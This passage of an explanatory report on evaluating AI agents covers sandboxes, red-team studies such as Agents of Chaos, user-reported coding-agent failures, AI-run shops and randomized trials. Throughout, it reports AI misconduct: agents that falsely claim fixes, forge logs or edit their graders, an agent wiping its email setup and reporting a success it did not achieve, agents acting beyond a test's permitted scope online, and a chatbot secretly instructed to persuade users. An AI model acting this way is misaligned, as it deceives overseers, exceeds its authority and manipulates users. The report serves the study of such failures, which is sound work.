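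The test also needs other parties with their own aims, such as honest customers, dishonest ones and a clerk who sometimes disagrees with the agent. The customers should remember what worked and be able to tell each other, because that is how the faulty wording spread. The test has to last long enough for customers to share what they learned.

The grader should then compare the final state of the environment with the agent's account of it. In another incident from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer told an agent to add code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. The agent then claimed to have undone the change, but the change was still there. A grader would have needed to check both the agent's messages and the files to detect the false report, since the messages alone would have looked like a success and the files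 alone like an ordinary bug. False reports can have further effects because people act on what an agent tells them.

False reports are a particular problem when judging the result takes expertise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

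The grader also has to check beyond the task's own files or records, or it will miss damage elsewhere, as when an agent deleted an experiment to free disk space.

### Four kinds of test environment

Developers can choose among several kinds of environment, which differ mainly in who responds to the agent. The last row of the table shows how each applies to the refund agent.

| | Scripted sandbox | Simulated business | Isolated live server | Real business |
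|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Programs with fixed rules | Simulated customers and suppliers | People and other agents taking part in the test | Customers, staff and suppliers |
| What it can reveal | Errors that the designers check for | Whether the agent stays on course over a long run | Failures nobody listed, especially under attack | Effects, including how people adapt |
| Main cost | Writing the tasks | Computing | Weeks of skilled people's time | Rent, wages, stock and any damage |
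| Repeatability | High | Fairly high, with several runs | Low, because participants learn | Very low, because a business has only one history |
| The faulty wording | Appears only if a test case contains it | Appears only if simulated customers look for tricks | Attackers may well find it, but not show how fast it would spread | Appears and spreads, at a cost of up to $200,000 a month |

A tester can reset a sandbox or a simulation and run a new version of the agent from the same starting point. The model's random choices will still make runs differ, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each version. Comparing two agents in real shops would require many similar shops, or a long period of switching between the agents while the season and the customers change. Sandboxes and simulations are therefore better for choosing between versions of an agent, though tests in real environments are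 better for discovering what they leave out.

### Agents of Chaos

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, put six agents on isolated live servers and invited people to break them. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, models that both have newer successors. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with 20 gigabytes of lasting storage, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and a command line with no restrictions on which tools it could use. The agents could also rewrite their own standing instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers made both friendly and hostile requests of them.

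In the best-documented case, a researcher told a made-up password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, so the researcher asked it to delete the email with the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for other ways and eventually offered to reset its entire email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice, and Ash announced that the reset was complete.

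In fact, Ash had wiped only the email software on its own machine. When the owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website, the message containing the secret was still there. Ash had cut itself off from its email, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand. A grader that checked through Ash's own email program would have found no message and might have recorded a success.

The other ten cases include agents that obeyed strangers, got into wasteful loops, accepted an impostor as their owner, and spread unsafe practices or damaging claims to other agents. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it supplied the number along with bank and medical details. Researchers who tested only the direct request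 would have recorded that this agent protects private data.

The paper also describes five attacks that failed. In one, an agent refused to help fake an email's sender.

### Why the cases give no rates

Shapira and colleagues state that their goal in *Agents of Chaos* was to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, and one example of each vulnerability is enough to show that. They chose their own approaches, changed them when an agent resisted, and presented selected cases, so their results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Estimating one would require counting failures and opportunities for failure in a sample that resembles real use.

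The study could also overstate or understate how often agents fail in ordinary use. People who are trying to break an agent will cause more failures than ordinary users, but a two-week study of six agents will miss most rare failures. Some details were specific to the setup. Ash lacked a delete tool because the installation was incomplete, and the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to start, so people had to prompt them. With better software, the agents might have had less reason to improvise and more chances to act unsupervised.

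A case can add an event to the list that a forecaster needs to consider. Before this study, few people would have listed "agent disables its own email to protect a stranger's secret". A developer can turn the case into an ordinary test by repeating the conversation 300 times from the same starting state, with and without a delete tool. If no run ends in a reset, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the chance of a reset in that conversation. The test doesn't measure how often users will start such a conversation.

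### Failures that users report

Larger collections of cases still don't count how many times a failure could have occurred. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues, which are problem reports posted by users, about 13 models and tools for coding, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures and kept 789. Three people read those and confirmed 547, after removing setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no practical impact.

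The team classified the failures by open coding, in which readers create categories as they go and later merge them. An incident could belong to several categories. Two annotators, after training on 100 issues, labeled separate sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The team also drew on 185 research papers and identified 33 types of risk. The table compares how often some of these types appeared in the two collections.

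| Type of failure | Incidents (of 547) | Research papers (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or restriction | 221 | 2 |
| Destroying data, code or files | 134 | 0 |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | 0 |
| Losing track of the project's state or earlier rules | 89 | 1 |
| Claiming work or checks without evidence of doing them | 86 | 0 |
| Forging evidence, such as a fake log | 53 | 0 |
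| Importing a software package that does not exist | 1 | 6 |

Researchers had mostly studied problems other than the ones users complained about. Part of this gap is probably a delay, because the papers go back to 2020, when few models could delete a file. The gap is still useful for designing tests. The environment should contain explicit restrictions and files worth protecting, and the grader should check at the end that the agent obeyed the restrictions and that the files are intact.

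The study's percentages are less useful for forecasting. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 incidents, or 60%, as high or critical in severity, but users are more likely to report a deleted database than a poorly named variable. More than 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. These tasks may be riskier, or developers may use agents for them more often. To tell which, a company would need to know how many tasks of each kind its agents had completed without trouble.

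### Simulated shops and real ones

A simulation has a known number of runs and can cover a year in a short time. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as possible from a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, moves stock into the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week.

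One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes an average of 60 to 100 million tokens (pieces of words). At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, this output would cost $1,200 to $2,000. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reports the average final balance over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The stated uncertainty for Opus 5 was about $2,100, too large to rank the two Claude models. The top ten models all ended with more than $7,300.

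Agents have done much worse running real shops. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run small shops in offices. The first, in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, lost money. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* later persuaded an agent running a shop in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

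In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It gave one agent a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported a promising start after two weeks. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a local news report from September, describes the company's San Francisco store as having no customers, nothing useful for sale and rapid losses.

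The simulation therefore did not predict the real shops' profits, although the comparison is loose. A store pays rent and wages, while the simulated machine costs $730 a year. The real agents also used various models, some much older than those at the top of the table. The café's early success could be due to curiosity about an AI manager, which would fade, and a one-day visit to the store is weak evidence about a whole year.

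The differences between the simulated and real customers are more informative. In the simulation, a well-stocked machine with reasonable prices will probably make some sales. In San Francisco, sales depended on people wanting to walk into the store. The journalists succeeded through persistent conversation, which is very different from a simulated purchase based on price and weather.

Andon Labs has used its real vending machines to improve the simulation. The second version added suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late deliveries, suppliers that go out of business, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. Each addition improves later forecasts of problems already encountered, but the listed additions do not include customers who work together to empty the machine.

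Vending-Bench could still rank models correctly by how well they run a shop, even if its dollar figures are wrong. To check this, someone would have to run several models in comparable real shops and see whether they ranked in the same order. The real shops so far differ in location, goods and customers, so their results can't show whether the ranking holds.

### Testing agents on an organization's own work

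Epoch AI tests agents on its own staff's work, which avoids some of the guesswork because the tasks come from the place where the agents would be used. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

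Graders then checked each result against the standards for an employee's work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead on Epoch's work, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. The two models roughly tied on the index.

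So a manager who used the index to choose between the models in November would have wrongly expected no difference. With so few tasks, part of the 17-point gap could be chance, and another organization might find a different gap. The index still helps with rougher distinctions. In October, models with openly available weights, which tend to score lower on the index, struggled even with well-defined tasks.

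The percentages are a poor guide to how much work a model would save. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the October results if a person had submitted it. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and finding and fixing the mistakes in an agent's version takes twelve. The organization then loses two hours by using the agent, even if the agent's work met 82% of the requirements. The effect on workload changes suddenly above some level of quality. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

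The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter measure, the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better software around them, so the increase isn't due to the models alone.

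### Scores that are too low or too high

The harness, also called the scaffold, can change a score more than a new model does. On the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to its provider, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do. Neither score predicts how the model would perform with a third harness, so a company that plans to use one would have to run the test again.

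Time limits can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent could solve every task in a test but needs between 50 and 70 minutes, with all times in between equally likely. With a limit of an hour, it scores 50%. A version that takes 10% less time needs 45 to 63 minutes and scores 83%, although it can't solve anything the old one couldn't. If real users are willing to wait two hours, both scores are too low and the difference between them is irrelevant. A short limit can also make an agent look too good, because the test ends before slow damage like the $2,400 bill appears or before errors build up.

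To find out why an agent got its score, a tester has to read the log, the record of what the agent received, did and produced. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* collects examples of problems that outcome scores had hidden. Some scores were too low: tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some tests, and a scoring fault in one benchmark understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Others were too high because agents had found the answers online, copied a fix from a project's later history or edited the program that graded them.

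Both errors can occur in the same test. The paper examines τ-Bench Airline, in which agents serve a simulated airline's customers. Because some tasks were faulty or ambiguous, the benchmark's scores understated by nearly half how reliably leading agents could succeed in all five of five attempts. But the logs also contained failures that the scores missed and that would probably be catastrophic in real use. A forecaster who corrected only for the flawed tasks would have become more confident in agents that were not ready for customers.

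AI models can help read the logs, but they make similar mistakes themselves. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the November round, Hong found that models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let a model grade its own work.

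### When a test has effects

A test in a real business affects real people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent managing Andon Labs' San Francisco store dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone had to remind the agent of the attendance policy it had written. The worker lost a job as part of an experiment, although the agent's effect may have been small, since many human managers would also have dismissed the worker, perhaps sooner.

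Tests on isolated servers can also have effects outside the experiment. After wiping its email software, Ash posted about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent from outside the experiment then added Ash to a public list of wrongdoers, accusing it of stealing a password. Nobody was hurt, but the researchers had not planned for this.

A more serious case came in August 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents had taken actions on the open internet outside the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that the institute identified 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some involved people who had no part in the test, though the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. The institute had deliberately allowed internet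 access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full abilities, and some of its instructions contained mistakes. The rate of 10 in 122 runs is therefore a poor forecast of how often agents would take such actions in ordinary use.

The institute could have prevented these actions by cutting off the internet, but then it would not have learned that the agents would take them. The rule of three helps estimate how much harm such a test can cause. If an agent does a certain kind of harm in a fraction p of its runs, a tester needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs will cause the harm three times on average, however rare it is. If the tester notices the first case immediately and stops, the average falls to just under one. Live monitoring is therefore especially valuable, but the institute had none designed for this test. It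 found out about the actions through a general system that detected unusual network traffic.

Testers can reduce the damage by replacing the most dangerous parts of the environment. They can connect the agent to a payment service with play money, deliver its emails only to volunteers, and keep backups of everything it can delete. These precautions are sensible, and they are essential when nobody could undo the harm. But each one replaces part of the world with an environment model. If the shop tested its refund agent with volunteers and play money, the volunteers might well discover the faulty wording. They would have no reason to post it on a forum, though, because a refund in play money is worth nothing to its readers.

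## Measuring effects in trials with people

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers give a system to a randomly chosen group of people and compare their results with those of a control group that doesn't get it. The results reflect what people asked the system and what they did with its answers, so researchers can estimate the system's effect without having to predict either.

### Why the assignment is random

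Suppose each person has two possible results: Y₁ with the system and Y₀ without it. The system's effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both. Comparing people who chose to use the system with people who chose not to gives

(average Y₁ of users) − (average Y₀ of non-users) = (average effect on users) + (average Y₀ of users − average Y₀ of non-users)

The last bracket is selection bias, the difference that would have existed between the groups anyway. Suppose programmers who choose to use an AI assistant finish 12 tasks a week, and programmers who work without one finish 9. If the users would have finished 11 without it, the assistant accounts for one task of the three-task difference, and selection bias accounts for the other two.

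If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the two groups would on average finish the same number of tasks if neither had it. Selection bias is therefore zero on average, and the difference between the groups estimates the assistant's effect. An output test can't provide this comparison, however many cases it contains, because nobody in it works without the system. A randomized comparison can also reveal harm from a self-fulfilling medical prediction, which a check of the model's accuracy can miss.

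In any one trial, chance can still put more of the fast programmers in one group. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95% of trials.

### Deciding what to compare

The choice of control group determines which effect a trial measures. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial, run through the Google Health app, of an AI agent that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. The control group used a chatbot with minimal instructions, so the trial can show what the agent adds compared with that chatbot, but not how either compares with a handwritten list of questions.

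The outcome measure needs construct validity, as a benchmark score does. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise some scores just by making answers longer or more fluent. It also recommends keeping the same model version throughout the trial, since an update partway through would mix the effects of two systems. Researchers have to watch for people in the control group using AI on their own. This contamination makes a helpful system's effect look smaller than it is.

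The trial also has to last long enough for the outcome to occur. A programming task takes hours, but a cancer that a radiologist misses may take two years to become apparent.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

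The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two scenarios each. Participants chose among five responses, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

The models did very well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the whole scenario. People who used the same models did not.

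| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group was significantly better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that it succeeded in up to about 48% of cases. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of response. The models alone chose the best response in 56.3% of cases on average, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

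The table shows two losses of information, the first because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues found that 16 of the 30 conversations they read began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

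The second loss occurred when people chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer. The exam questions skip both steps at which people lost information, because each question contains all the necessary facts and the examiner marks the model's own answer.

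A forecaster who used simulated patients would have been wrong about both people's average performance and which scenarios they found difficult, even though simulated patients seem closer to the real task because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best response or none did. A 10-point difference in the simulated patients' accuracy at choosing a response went with a difference of only about two to three points among people. Their accuracy at naming conditions was unrelated to people's.

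The participants were asked to imagine having the symptoms, and someone with a real headache may describe it better, or worse if they are frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how much today's chatbots help patients, though it still strongly supports the conclusion that a developer can't infer how much a chatbot helps patients from its medical knowledge.

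### Help for people with medical training

Trained users can gain a great deal from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on cases with or without one. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. Medical students may know better than untrained users which facts to give a model and which suggestions to believe. But the two trials used different cases, so the difference in their results may not be due to training.

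Better diagnoses on written cases do not necessarily make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The clinics' record system included a language model that commented automatically on the notes of clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have access to the model and 51 to use the ordinary record system.

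The trial assigned officers rather than patients because an officer who had seen the model's advice on one patient might apply it to the next. This prevents some contamination but gives the trial less information, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. If each officer sees m patients and the correlation between those patients' results is ρ, the trial is about as informative as one that assigns patients individually and has 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) as many patients. The trial analyzed 9,347 patients, about 91 per officer. With a correlation of just 0.01 (an assumed figure), it would be about as informative as a trial with 4,900 individually assigned patients.

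Expert reviewers found that officers with the model wrote better notes. The odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the model, and the odds for an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the model prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 prevented to one caused. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

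One reason may be that officers often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Predicting the model's effect from the quality of its warnings would have meant assuming that people act on them.

Most patients at a primary care clinic also get better whatever the officer does, so there are few failures to prevent. Hospital admissions and deaths matter more to patients but were even rarer, with 31 in the main analysis. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in them.

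### Developers who would not work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly people can misjudge an effect when they have no control group. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked 16 experienced developers to list a total of 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.

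The outcome was the change in average time per task:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can increase those numbers without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code. In this trial, the developers defined each task before the coin toss, so only the time taken could vary.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
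|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% interval for the measured change in time taken runs from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown was probably real, though its size is uncertain. The experts got the direction wrong despite having detailed information about the trial and a financial incentive to be accurate, and so did the developers, even after doing the work. A company that asks its staff how much time AI saves them could make the same mistake.

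The trial measured the slowdown with models that are now outdated. The developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time, on projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other developers or later models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026), a report from February, estimates the change in time at −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

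Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI on a task.

Suppose every task takes ten hours without AI. With AI, half of the tasks take nine hours and the other half take two, so the average falls to 5.5 hours, a saving of 45%. If developers submit only the tasks that take nine hours with AI, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. With proper random assignment, that is the right answer for the submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the developers' work.

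Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This problem is worse because it makes the two groups of tasks different even within the trial. If the unfinished tasks were the hardest, working without AI would look faster than it was. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

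METR believes the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) offers some support. AI saved about 6% of the time across the whole sample, but about 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to speed up substantially. If the tasks that developers withheld were mostly of that kind, leaving them out lowered the estimate. How much it did so is unknown because nobody measured those tasks.

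METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether they might have to work without AI, but even more of them might refuse to join. As fewer people are willing to work without AI, comparing a new version with the old one may become easier than comparing AI with no AI. An AI developer deciding on an update also needs that comparison between versions.

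### More cancers found at screening

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening did not have this problem with participation. In Europe, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one with AI. The AI system sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then examined the low-risk mammograms, and two examined the high-risk ones.

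| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found 76 more cancers and did not raise more false alarms. This is strong evidence that AI improved detection. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) mentions an interim analysis of the trial, which also found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

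The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screenings. These are often aggressive, and a program that catches dangerous cancers early should have fewer of them. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups (0.65 to 1.18) extends from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The difference was only 11 cancers. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

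ecancer nevertheless reports that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%. The trial's purpose was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Gommers and colleagues had set the margin at 20%, and the upper end of the interval is 18%, so the trial succeeded. A hospital can conclude that AI is unlikely to raise the rate of interval cancers by more than a fifth, but not that it lowers the rate. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 12%.

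Finding 76 more cancers early prevented at most a few later ones. Women were assigned at random to two groups of almost equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. By the end of the two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the difference of 65 may be due to chance. The rest presumably consists of cancers that, without AI, would have been found only later or would never have caused symptoms. Early detection may help women whose cancers would have been found later, but women whose cancers would never have caused symptoms would get treatment they did not need. Results from later screening rounds could help distinguish these two kinds of cancer.

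### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Because these experiments randomly assign people to conversations, they measure the causal effect of a persuasive conversation. Forecasting the effects of ordinary use also requires estimating how often such conversations happen.

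Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both in one trial. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and had people use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The covert group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation.
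- The open group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.
- The control group used the ordinary chatbot, then had a conversation about autumn.

The single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points toward the chatbot's side. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, and the covert argument had an effect of 0.034, which was barely distinguishable from zero.

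The tenfold gap is roughly the product of two smaller ones. The first arose because the covert message often didn't reach people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see it. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics for conversation. They calculate that reaching the same share of people without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

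The covert instructions raised the share of people who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives the effect on the people whom the message reached because of the instructions:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the instructions had no effect on anyone who did not receive the argument. Failure to reach people therefore explains a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five means that the message had a much smaller effect on those who received it. The median length of the argument in a conversation was 54 words when it was covert and 212 when it was open.

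Timing probably also contributed. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the average. That comparison is weaker evidence because those people were not a random group. In a separate experiment early in the study, a persuasive conversation about social media had an effect of 0.168 standard deviations, which fell to 0.101 after three weeks, a decline that a trial ending with the conversation would not measure.

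The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried this could lose customers, and the attempt would be easier to notice if the chatbot argued more forcefully.

The trial may overstate the covert effect in ordinary use, because Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic on which few people have firm views. A determined company might produce a larger effect than the trial did by training a model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions. Even a small average effect could do harm, since one point could decide a close election.

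### How soon a result goes out of date

Trials take time, and developers may replace a system before anyone reads the results.

| Trial | System tested | Start | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | Mammography software | April 2021 | January 2026 | 57 |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 |
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 |
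| Agweyu and colleagues | Assistant in a clinic's record system | April 2025 | June 2026 | 14 |
| Velez and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 5 |

The delay depends largely on the outcome being measured. Researchers can time a programming task the same day, but the mammography trial had to follow women for two years. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. A hospital that buys a later version has to assume that it works at least as well as the one tested.

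A forecaster can still use an old trial by separating what depends on the model from what depends on people. A newer chatbot may know more medicine, but patients will still decide which symptoms to mention unless it asks. A developer could test whether the new model asks better questions, then run a small trial to see whether people's answers improve. This is quicker than repeating the whole study, but it relies on correctly identifying the cause of the original failure.

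*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends accepting a new causal claim only if p is below 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 200 trials. The mammography trial's higher share of cancers found at screening (p = 0.031) and the covert persuasion effect (p = 0.025, in a test for change in only one direction) would both miss this threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false claims but requires larger and slower trials.

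### When one person's result depends on everyone else's

The comparison between Y₁ and Y₀ assumes that one person's result does not depend on who else has the system. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and researchers give a random half of them an AI tool that improves applications. In the group with the tool, 14% get a job, compared with 6% of the others. The researchers correctly conclude that having the tool raises an applicant's chance by eight percentage points. But if everyone gets the tool, there are still only 100 jobs, so 10% of applicants get one, the same as before the tool existed.

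The refund agent causes the opposite error. If its approvals make the faulty wording spread, the clerks' losses rise too, so comparing the agent's losses with theirs understates its effect.

Researchers can reduce both errors by assigning whole groups that have little contact with each other, such as towns or separate job markets, and comparing groups where everyone has the system with groups where nobody does. This requires many groups because, as with the clinical officers in Kenya, thousands of people in a few groups provide much less information than the same number assigned individually.

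Some effects spread too widely to leave an unaffected control group. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the wider world. The covert persuasion trial suggests this may be because persuasive conversations seldom arise spontaneously. But if chatbots had shifted a national election result by a point, the shift would be hard to detect, because there would be no otherwise identical country without chatbots for comparison.

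## Releasing in stages and revising the forecast

A trial measures a system's effect on the people who take part, but some effects appear only when many more people can use it. In a staged release, the developer first gives the system to a few users, with limited permissions, and widens access only if the results are acceptable. Each stage tests a forecast, which the developer can correct before the next stage begins.

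### Setting limits and stop conditions

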